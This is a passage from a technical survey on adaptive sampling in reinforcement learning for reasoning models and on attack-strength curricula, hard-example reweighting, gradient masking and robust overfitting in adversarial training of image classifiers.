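How often this happens depends on the success rate, p. With 16 answers per prompt, the chance that they are all correct or all wrong is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. That is about 0.003% at p = 0.5, but 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.99. A fixed set of prompts therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

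*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this through dynamic sampling. The program draws prompts at random, generates 16 answers to each, and discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, continuing until the batch is full. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. Four other changes to GRPO raised the score from 30 to 42, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50.

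Dynamic sampling generates more answers per training step. Yu and colleagues report that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and the time per step depends mostly on the slowest answers. Generating the discarded answers still takes compute, though. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found, contrary to Yu and colleagues, that a model trained with dynamic sampling was less accurate than one trained without it after a peak at around step 75. The sampling also used more compute.

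Discarding prompts also loses some of the hard ones. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 16 answers have only a 28% chance of including a correct one, so dynamic sampling usually discards the problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this bias towards prompts of medium difficulty and generates more answers to hard prompts instead. With 64 answers, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 73%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives rare correct answers more weight in training, arguing that dynamic sampling makes poor use of them.

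In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) predict the success rate on each prompt and use it to decide how many answers to generate for that prompt, keeping the total fixed. Their method outperformed generating the same number of answers for every prompt on several benchmarks.

### Faster learning

The p(1 − p) score can be used directly to choose prompts. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, usually draw four times as many questions as they need, have the model answer each one eight times, and train on the quarter with the highest scores. In five comparisons across three training algorithms, this method reached the baseline's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher.

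The method reduces training time by less than it reduces the number of steps, because it generates more answers per step, about four times as many in smaller runs. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, this raised the time per step from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps on one dataset roughly halved the training time. The overhead was only 2.5% with an algorithm that already generates hundreds of answers per question. Foster and colleagues also report better results on maths datasets that they did not use for training, which is some evidence that the method improves more than speed.

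Alternatively, training may only make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tests this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Plain reinforcement learning improved results when models had few attempts, but its results were less stable when they had many. The curriculum did more to help models solve problems they previously could not.

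### Harder and unfamiliar problems

Results on problems harder than those in training are mixed. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes SEC, a method that chooses problem categories by the average size of their advantages. It reports clear gains over random order in planning, inductive reasoning and mathematics, especially on problems harder than the training set.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from schedules fixed in advance. They gave every schedule the same number of updates and tested models on logic puzzles and word problems that needed more reasoning steps than any in training. One small model trained on word problems with one to five steps. Its accuracy on problems with eleven or more steps rose from 3% before training to 28% with an easy-to-hard schedule and 27% with uniform sampling. *On the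 Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) did find a benefit on the same kind of logic puzzle, with 44.8% for easy-to-hard order and 41.2% for a random mix. Neither result shows whether adaptive sampling helps, because these schedules did not respond to the model's performance.

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, ran a more direct test. They trained models on reasoning problems generated by programs with adjustable settings, then tested them on settings kept out of training. Their own method gives each problem a regret of zero if the model never solves it, and otherwise one minus the model's success rate. It favours settings with high average regret, makes small random changes to them, and sometimes tries completely new ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two tasks after long training runs. In Dice, the model calculates the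 exact probability of an outcome when rolling several dice. In Largest Island, it finds the largest connected area on a grid.

| Method | Training problems | Dice | Largest Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Fixed pool of settings | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| PLR | Fixed pool, chosen by regret | 31.2 | 52.0 |
| SEC | Fixed pool, chosen by size of advantage | 33.3 | 48.3 |
| Domain randomisation | New settings at random | 23.4 | 45.2 |
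| Frontier learning | New settings near those with high regret | 71.8 | 73.7 |

Choosing adaptively from a fixed pool made little difference on Dice and helped somewhat on Largest Island. In shorter runs on two puzzle tasks, SEC scored four to five points below uniform sampling. Faro and colleagues also tested dynamic sampling on Dice, with the same total number of generated answers as the other methods. It reached 25.4%, below uniform sampling, although its results varied widely between runs.

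The large gains came from creating new problems near the limit of the model's ability. When Faro and colleagues added random new settings to PLR on Dice, accuracy was 33.5%. Making small changes to existing settings instead raised it to 62.5% with regret-based selection and 47.1% without. The models were tested on new settings of the same kind of task they had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would carry over to a different kind of task.

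## How is attack difficulty adjusted during adversarial training?

Methods that fit the attack to the model's current state mostly improve accuracy on unaltered images or save computing time. The time saved can be large, since attacking only half of the training images keeps most of the robustness gained by attacking them all. Under strong tests, these methods add at most a few points of robustness, and some early gains disappeared when researchers used stronger attacks or compared against better-trained baselines.

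### Projected gradient descent

Nearly all of these methods modify projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack from the first section that standard adversarial training uses. After a random start, every step applies the same update:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α × sign(∇ₓℓ(xᵏ, y)) )

Here xᵏ is the altered image after k steps, y is the correct label, α is the step size, and the gradient ∇ₓℓ of the loss contains one number per pixel. PGD uses only the sign of each number, brightening the pixel by α if the sign is positive and darkening it by α if it is negative. The projection Π keeps every pixel within the limit ε.

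Take two pixels, a limit of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2. If the gradient stays positive for the first pixel and negative for the second, the attack proceeds like this:

| Step | Change to first pixel | Change to second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | +5 | −1 |
| 1 | +7 | −3 |
| 2 | +8 (cut from +9) | −5 |
| 3 | +8 | −7 |
| 4 | +8 | −8 (cut from −9) |

In a real image the signs can change between steps.

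Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the training update takes one more of each. Training against ten-step PGD therefore needs about 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a weaker attack that takes a single step of size ε, so training against it needs only twice as much compute as ordinary training.

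A developer can make PGD harder to withstand by raising the perturbation limit, ε, or by searching more thoroughly within it. Taking more steps helps only up to a point. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) varied the number of PGD steps used in training from 10 to 40, with a step size of ε/6, and the robustness of the trained models hardly changed. Twelve steps of that size are enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

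### Adding steps as the model copes

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, argue that a model trained on a strong attack from the start overfits to that attack. Their curriculum starts with unaltered images and adds one PGD step at a time, up to seven on CIFAR-10. After every epoch, they measure the model's accuracy on validation images against all the attack strengths used so far, and they add a step when it has not improved for ten epochs. The number of steps is the same for every image.

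The curriculum caused forgetting, in that models lost accuracy against weaker attacks as they trained on stronger ones. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, one model's accuracy against six-step PGD was close to 100% after the seven-step stage but fell below 10% during the nine-step stage. Cai and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal numbers of images attacked at each strength used so far. They also rounded each pixel to 4 bits, or 16 brightness levels, before the model processed it, which leaves an attacker with fewer distinct images to choose from.

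The table shows how these parts contributed on CIFAR-10 with one of their networks. The figures are union accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. The set included PGD with 1 to 100 steps, a different optimisation attack, and attacks built on a substitute model.

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.4 | 46.3 |
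| Curriculum | 41.1 | 62.8 |
| Mixed strengths, no curriculum | 38.7 | 39.9 |
| Curriculum and mixed strengths | 2.9 | 65.9 |

On its own, the curriculum made the model about four points less robust. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it shortens training but doesn't increase robustness. Adding attacks of mixed strengths produced a model that scored 73.4% against attacks of up to seven steps but only 2.9% against the full set. The model had learnt to resist one search, but a longer search still found inputs that fooled it.

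The best result, 65.9%, depends on rounding, which can cause gradient masking because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. Cai and colleagues note that other researchers had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence. They list no test attack designed to bypass rounding in their own model, so the 65.9% may be too high.

### Measuring how well the attack has converged

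Wang and colleagues argue that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. Extra steps can overshoot, and the same number of steps can produce a strong attack on one image and a weak one on another. They instead measure how close PGD has come to the highest loss it can reach, using a quantity called the first-order stationary condition:

c(xᵏ) = max over x in X of ⟨x − xᵏ, ∇ₓℓ(xᵏ)⟩ = ε‖∇ₓℓ(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x⁰, ∇ₓℓ(xᵏ)⟩

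X is the set of allowed images and x⁰ is the original. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists pixel by pixel and adding the products, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The whole expression estimates how much further the loss could rise within the limit if the gradient stayed the same.

In the two-pixel example, the changes after step 2 are +8 and −5. If the gradient is 0.03 for the first pixel and −0.01 for the second, the largest possible rise in the loss is 8 × (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.32, and the attack has already achieved 8 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.29. That leaves c = 0.03, the gain from making the second pixel three levels darker. When c reaches zero, the attack can gain nothing more by following the gradient.

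In dynamic training, PGD stops perturbing an image as soon as c falls to a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold declines steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs, so the attacks start weak and get stronger. This schedule is fixed in advance, but the number of steps needed to reach the threshold depends on the image and the current model.

The idea came from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues used FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs. The final model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, so strong attacks early in training were unnecessary and possibly harmful.

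They then compared dynamic training with standard adversarial training and with Cai and colleagues' step-count curriculum on a wide residual network, a large image classifier. The figures are percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column is for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to make the model prefer a wrong class to the right one.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
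|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Step-count curriculum | 77.4 | 57.2 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Dynamic | 85.0 | 63.5 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

The step-count curriculum did slightly better than standard training against FGSM, but 4.5 points worse against Carlini–Wagner, which Wang and colleagues regard as the strongest attack in the test. It also lost ten points on unaltered images. Dynamic training gained 7.4 points against FGSM, 2.9 against PGD and only 0.5 against Carlini–Wagner. Testing only with FGSM would have made both methods look like improvements.

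*DAC-LoRA* (2025) reuses the convergence criterion when adapting existing models with few examples. It starts with the weakest version of an attack and increases the strength until the criterion's value c falls below the current threshold. The same procedure works with other iterative attacks.

### Stopping when the attack succeeds

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler signal, whether the model misclassifies the altered image. In its method, friendly adversarial training, PGD stops on each image once the attack succeeds or up to three steps later. If the attack never succeeds, PGD runs to its usual maximum. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the difficulty rises without a schedule.

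One argument for limiting attack strength is that full-strength PGD can push an altered cat image deep into the region the model classifies as dog. The model then has to label that image "cat" while labelling nearby unaltered dogs "dog", which makes both hard to learn. An attack that stops just past the boundary between the classes places fewer altered cats among unaltered dogs.

On a wide residual network, friendly training scored 89.3% on unaltered images, compared with 87.3% for standard training. Robustness hardly differed: accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.1% and 45.8%, respectively, and both methods scored 46.8% under Carlini–Wagner. Friendly training also saved compute because it needed fewer passes through the network to build its attacks.

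Robustness improved when Zhang and colleagues doubled the training limit to 16 brightness levels while keeping the test limit at 8. Friendly training then scored 87.0% on unaltered images, 49.9% under PGD and 48.7% under Carlini–Wagner. In a separate test on a smaller network, standard training largely failed with limits that high.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that stopping PGD early in this way improves accuracy on unaltered images and keeps accuracy under ten-step PGD about the same, but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and a random search that uses no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to this variety, its fixed settings and its automatic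 checks that the attacks have converged.

In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues compared friendly training with a better baseline, standard adversarial training stopped early to avoid robust overfitting. Under AutoAttack, the baseline scored 51.7% and friendly training 47.5%, although friendly training was 2.8 points better on unaltered images. Under 20-step PGD, the baseline scored 55.1%, compared with 45.8% in the earlier comparisons, so friendly training trailed by five points instead of leading by four.

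### A different limit for each image

The methods described so far change how thoroughly PGD searches within a fixed perturbation limit, whereas Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, change the limit itself. An image already close to another class needs only a small change to cross the boundary, so an attack that uses the full limit can push it much too far past the boundary.

To measure the overshoot, they train a second classifier on the main model's features, using only unaltered images. For each attacked image, s is the probability that this classifier gives to its top class minus the probability that it gives to the correct one. The limit for the next epoch is

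ε_new = min( ε_max, (ρ/s) × ε_old )

where ρ is the overshoot that the developer accepts. With ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.5, a limit of 8 levels shrinks to 3.2. If s is 0.1 in the next epoch, the limit grows to 6.4. An image that the second classifier still labels correctly has s = 0 and gets the full limit back. Yang and Xu also raise ρ from 0.05 to 0.3 in the course of training, so attacks become stronger over time.

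They tested the method on a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one in the comparisons above. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7 | 43.7 | 92.7 | 51.1 |
| Friendly | 88.3 | 43.3 | 93.5 | 50.6 |
| Adaptive limits | 88.3 | 44.3 | 93.8 | 52.3 |

Adaptive limits kept friendly training's gain in accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images without its small loss of robustness. Robustness was about one point higher than with standard training. When Yang and Xu combined adaptive limits with TRADES, a training loss that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.2 points on SVHN.

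Some images may need a larger limit. Yang and Xu raised the maximum by 25%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD reached 51.7%, compared with 49.0% for standard training. Accuracy on unaltered images was 86.9%, still higher than with standard training. They did not report AutoAttack results for this version alongside the PGD figure, so some of the gain might disappear under a stronger test.

### Learning how to attack

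Jia and colleagues replace the hand-written rules with a second neural network, called the strategy network. It receives an image and outputs probabilities for three PGD settings: the perturbation limit (3 to 15 levels), the step size (1 to 6 levels) and the number of steps (3 to 15). The program draws a combination at random using these probabilities, attacks the image with it, and trains the classifier on the result.

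The strategy network can't learn by ordinary gradient descent, because choosing a whole number of steps has no gradient. Jia and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The reward has three parts:

1. The classifier's loss on the attacked image, which favours strong attacks.
2. How well the classifier withstands a standard ten-step PGD attack after one training step on that image.
3. How well it classifies the unaltered image after the same step.

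The second and third parts matter because the strongest attack isn't always the most useful for training. In a test on ResNet-18, leaving them out lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.9% to 49.1%.

The strategy network developed an easy-to-hard curriculum without being instructed to. It began by using the whole range of limits, then increasingly chose the largest ones. On a wide residual network, the learned strategy improved all three training methods that Jia and colleagues added it to. The third method, AWP, perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs during training. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10.

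| Base method | Unaltered, base | Unaltered, with learned strategy | AutoAttack, base | AutoAttack, with learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, stopped early | 85.2 | 86.2 | 51.7 | 53.6 |
| TRADES | 85.7 | 85.2 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| AWP | 85.6 | 87.7 | 53.9 | 55.5 |

This is the best evidence in this section that adapting the attack can improve robustness, because the gains of 0.8 to 1.9 points were measured under AutoAttack and against a well-trained baseline. The same study reports a much larger gain of almost ten points under 20-step PGD, but over the original, weaker version of standard training.

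The training limit could reach 15 levels while the baselines used 8, so larger attacks might explain some of the improvement. But the learned strategy also did better than a random search over the same ranges, which suggests the choice of settings matters too.

The method improves robustness but needs more compute. Training a ResNet-18 took 365 minutes instead of 261, or 40% longer, even with settings that Jia and colleagues chose partly for speed. The method and the baseline were therefore not compared at equal compute. Training the baseline for longer might not have helped, because of robust overfitting, but a developer could have used the extra time to train a larger network.

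### Saving compute with weak attacks

If the model is easy to fool early in training, a developer can start with an attack that needs little compute, purely to save time. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a schedule with 70 epochs of FGSM followed by fewer than ten of PGD. If PGD uses ten steps and training stops at epoch 78, this schedule takes roughly a quarter of the compute needed to use PGD throughout.

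Continuing to train with a weak, single-step attack risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist that attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that after 200 epochs of FGSM training with random starts on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.2% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. A variant called N-FGSM avoided the collapse and finished with 83.3% and 37.0%, so comparing the two models only on unaltered images would have favoured the one that failed under attack.

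*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) also uses such a schedule for the limit ε when fine-tuning models whose original training was not adversarial.

### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save compute is to build fewer attacks. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, train on a coreset, a small weighted subset that stands in for the full dataset. Every so often, the program attacks all the training images and computes the gradient of the loss on each attacked image with respect to the model's parameters. It then looks for a subset S and weights γⱼ that minimise

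‖ Σ over all i of gᵢ − Σ over j in S of γⱼ gⱼ ‖

where gᵢ is the gradient for image i. Finding the best subset exactly is intractable, so the program uses a fast approximate search, usually over whole batches and with gradients from the last layer only. It trains on the chosen subset for several epochs before selecting again.

The method is designed to take nearly the same training steps as with the full dataset, so it doesn't deliberately favour hard images. Its weights are similar to the correction in importance sampling. The table shows results for one version of the method with two kinds of PGD training. The SVHN attacks limit the overall size of the change to an image (an L2 limit) instead of the change to each pixel.

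| Measure | CIFAR-10, all images | CIFAR-10, 50% subset | SVHN, all images | SVHN, 30% subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered accuracy (%) | 83.1 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 41.4 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 50.4 |
| Training time (minutes) | 293 | 148 | 389 | 126 |

Training was two to three times faster, while robustness rose in one case and fell in the other. The rise on CIFAR-10 is surprising for a method that only approximates full training. Both used the same training settings, so robust overfitting may have weakened the full-data baseline. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested each model with attacks similar to those used in training, so these figures don't establish how the models would perform under AutoAttack. In another experiment, their subsets produced more robust models than random subsets of the same size.

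Training on a coreset leaves out the unselected images until the next selection. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, keep every image but attack only a fixed part of the dataset. The model trains only on unaltered versions of the rest.

Adversarial training on one class can also make a model more robust on other classes. A model trained with attacks on only the cat images in CIFAR-10 correctly classified 37.8% of attacked test images from the other nine classes. The figure was 17.1% when only the car images were attacked, and almost zero with ordinary training. Attacking classes that were harder to classify generally made the model more robust on the others.

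Losch and colleagues then selected images from all classes, starting with the hardest. They measured difficulty by how uncertain an ordinary classifier was about each image, averaged over its training. These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit:

| Share of images attacked in training | Robust accuracy (%) | Unaltered accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1 | 91.9 |
| 20% | 59.1 | 91.2 |
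| 30% | 63.3 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| 100% | 69.0 | 89.2 |

Attacking half of the images kept 96% of the robustness achieved by attacking all of them. Attacking images from a variety of classes also mattered. Attacking only cats, which make up 10% of the dataset, gave an overall robust accuracy of 39.0%, compared with 52.1% for attacking the hardest 10% of images from all classes.

Attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet, while starting with the easiest images did much worse. Random selection also requires less computation. With the seven-step attack used here, attacking half of the images reduces the number of passes through the network by about 44%. Ranking the images first requires an additional run of ordinary training, so the reduction is only about 31% if that run is as long as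 the adversarial one.

The savings can be larger when developers plan to reuse the model. Losch and colleagues trained a model on one dataset, attacking 30% of the images and giving those images extra weight in the loss, then retrained only the final layers on another dataset. The model's robustness on the new dataset was close to that of a model trained with attacks on every image. Choosing the images to attack at random was again competitive with choosing the hardest ones.

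## Why can concentrating on hard examples make a model less robust?

Concentrating on hard examples can make a model less robust in two ways. The model may learn to resist only the kind of attack used in training, so it looks robust until someone attacks it differently. It may also memorise the hard images, which doesn't help it with new ones. GAIRAT, a reweighting method, is the best-known example of the first problem. It beat standard adversarial training by seven points in its original tests, but later scored almost ten points lower than standard training under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks from the previous section.

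### Giving more weight to images near the boundary

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that adversarial training uses up a model's capacity, because classifying an image correctly after every allowed change is much harder than classifying the image alone. They found that networks large enough to fit ordinary training data completely could hardly reach zero error on attacked data within 100 epochs. They concluded that the model should use its limited capacity on "attackable" images, which lie close to the boundary between classes. "Guarded" images, which lie far from the boundary, become more common as training goes on and would dominate if all images had equal weight.

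GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting attack steps. While PGD attacks an image, the program counts the number of steps, κ, for which the model still gives the right answer. An image that the model gets wrong before the attack starts has κ = 0, and one that survives the whole attack has κ = K, the total number of steps. The program then multiplies the image's loss by

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 × (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

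and divides by the sum of the weights in the batch. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as κ increases, and λ sets where the fall happens. The table uses K = 10 and λ = −1, the settings given by Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, for a batch with one image per row.

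| Steps survived, κ | Weight | Share of the batch's total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.0002% |

With equal weights, each image would have a 17% share. Under GAIRAT, an image that the model still classifies correctly after all ten attack steps gets about 1/160,000 of the weight of one it gets wrong from the start. The weights add almost no computing time because the attack has to run anyway. They apply only after an initial period, such as the first 30 of 100 epochs, because the decision boundary is not very informative until the model has learned more.

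Zhang and colleagues tested GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network. At the end of training, its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training. Part of this gap arose because the model trained with the standard method had got worse late in training. At each model's best point in training, the scores were 57.81% for GAIRAT and 51.96% for standard adversarial training. GAIRAT lost only about one point of accuracy on unaltered images.

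### Gradient masking

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, slightly changed the attack by multiplying the classifier's class scores by a constant α before softmax, the function that turns them into probabilities. They did this only while searching for adversarial inputs. The scaling can change the direction in which the attack moves, but it doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the model gives the same answer for any given input.

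| Model | PGD, 20 steps | Same attack, α = 10 | PGD, 5 × 40 steps | Same attack, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Scaling the scores made the attack weaker against the standard model but much stronger against GAIRAT. If each model faces the attack that works best against it, GAIRAT is about three points less robust than the standard model. The comparison is imperfect because the figures without scaling come from the original GAIRAT study, while Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT for their own tests.

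GAIRAT's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Many inputs within the perturbation limit still fooled the model, but PGD could no longer find them by following the gradient.

This can happen when a model's scores are close together. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat a score of 0.6 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0 for each of eight other classes. To fool it, an attacker only has to raise "dog" slightly relative to "cat". But PGD is designed to lower the probability of "cat", which raising the score of any other class can do. The gradient pushes each of those scores up in proportion to the class's current probability. "Dog" has a probability of 14% and the other eight classes have 70% between them, so only 17% of the upward push goes to "dog". Multiplying the scores by α = 10 changes them to 6, 5 and 0, which raises the share going to "dog" to 95%.

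Hitaj and colleagues argue that GAIRAT's weights make the model less robust by biasing it towards some images and causing it to ignore others. Training probably gives almost no reward for higher confidence on guarded images, so the model's scores stay close together. This would explain why multiplying the scores by ten helps the attacker. Running an attack for longer is a common way to check whether it is too weak, but even 200 small PGD steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

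### Results under AutoAttack

Hitaj and colleagues had not yet run AutoAttack on their retrained model, but Fakorede and colleagues later used AutoAttack to test GAIRAT and several related methods. The table shows average robust accuracy over four runs with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Square is AutoAttack's random-search attack, run on its own.

| Training | PGD, 100 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
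|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 54.5 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| GAIRAT | 57.1 | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| MAIL | 58.9 | 58.3 | 47.1 |
| MART | 56.5 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| VIR | 59.8 | 60.5 | 51.9 |
| TRADES | 54.8 | 59.2 | 53.1 |
| TRADES with VIR | 57.6 | 59.7 | 54.6 |

A random search should find fewer inputs that fool a model than a gradient-based attack does. This holds for the standard model, but the random search finds more against GAIRAT, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. GAIRAT's AutoAttack score is 9.6 points below that of standard training, and 15 points below on a smaller ResNet-18. MAIL, which weights images by how far the correct class's probability exceeds that of the most likely wrong class, has a milder form of the same problem.

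Hitaj and colleagues mention that the original GAIRAT model, trained with extra data, scored 59% under AutoAttack. The extra data probably explain this score, because *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) lists an earlier method that scored 59.6% with extra data but without GAIRAT's weights.

*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that an image can be safe from one attack but vulnerable to another, so the weights are misleading if the attacker uses a different method from the one used in training. It proposes grouping each image with its attacked versions and changing the weights only within that group, so that training never skips an image completely. The study reports better results than both standard training and ordinary reweighting when the test attack differs from the training attack.

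VIR, the method developed by Fakorede and colleagues, sets the weight to

w = a × exp(−γp) × D + β

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class on the unaltered image, D measures how much the attack changes the model's predictions, and a, γ and β are constants. VIR avoids most of the damage, but it scores no better than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Using only the part of the weight that depends on p raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 51.6% to 54.5%, but lowered it from 47.9% to 45.5% under AutoAttack.

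Adding VIR to TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, improved AutoAttack accuracy by 1.5 points on the larger network and 2.7 on the smaller one. But VIR also strengthened the robustness term for every image. In plain TRADES, the term's multiplier was 6 for the larger network and 4 for the smaller. With VIR it was at least 8 for both, because each weight was at least 1.6 and the program multiplied it by 5. Some of the gain may therefore come from stronger regularisation overall rather than from weighting images differently.

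### Robust overfitting

Training on hard images can reduce robustness even without gradient masking. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The fall usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Robust overfitting is why the standard model in the original GAIRAT experiments ended about five points below its best robust accuracy, although its accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the problem as more severe at large perturbation limits than at a limit of 2/255 (2 of the 255 brightness levels).

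Zhang and colleagues thought that the guarded images caused robust overfitting by crowding out the hard ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured each image's difficulty by averaging its loss under attack over all training epochs, then comparing this average with those of the other images in the dataset:

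d(x) = P(L(x) > L(x′)) + ½ P(L(x) = L(x′))

Here L is the average loss and x′ is an image drawn at random from the dataset. Difficulty ranges from near 0 for the easiest images to near 1 for the hardest. If the losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 in this report's four-item example were averages over training, the difficulties would be 0.25, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.875. The hardest images in CIFAR-10 tend to be unusual, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled.

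Liu and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 models for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10, with equal numbers from each class. Under PGD training with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the easy images produced no robust overfitting, but the random ones did. Models trained on the hardest images did little better than guessing on attacked test images. Training for longer and changing the optimiser didn't help.

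Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a larger network in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked images by how often the model got them wrong during training. The figures are test accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Training images | Ordinary training, unaltered | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
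|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5 | 61.6 | 39.6 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6 | 19.9 | 8.7 |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest in ordinary training, so bad labels alone can't explain the failure. It appeared only when the model also had to resist attacks.

When Liu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the model learned the easy images first. When the loss on the hardest images later began to fall quickly, the error on attacked test images rose.

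### The Gaussian-mixture theorem

Liu and colleagues also proved that training on harder examples gives worse results in a simplified setting. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the data come from K groups of different difficulty. An example from group k is

x = y × r_k × η + noise

where η is a fixed direction of length 1 and the noise is standard Gaussian noise in every dimension. The number r_k controls how far apart the two classes are, so a small r_k means that they overlap more and the group is harder. The training examples all come from one group, l, while the test examples come from all of them.

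The model is a linear classifier that uses adversarial training, and the attacker can move each example a distance of up to ε. As in the theory of reweighting described earlier, training leads to the boundary with the widest possible margin. The error on attacked test data is then

R = Σ p_k × P(Z > r_k × g(r_l) − ε)

where p_k is the share of test examples from group k and Z is a standard normal variable. The term g(r_l) measures how well the direction the model has learned matches η, and it is larger when the training group is easier. Training on easier examples therefore gives a lower error, even on the hard groups.

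Suppose all test examples have r = 3, and g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.5 after training on hard ones. The error rates are 0.3% and 6.7% without an attack, and 4.5% and 30.9% under an attack with ε = 1. The gap grows from about 6 to 26 percentage points because the attack moves many more examples across the poorly aligned boundary.

The proof requires training data that remain separable under attack and many more dimensions than examples. For 10,000 examples, it requires more than 900,000 dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. The theorem explains how hard examples could cause this problem, but it doesn't apply directly to the CIFAR-10 experiments.

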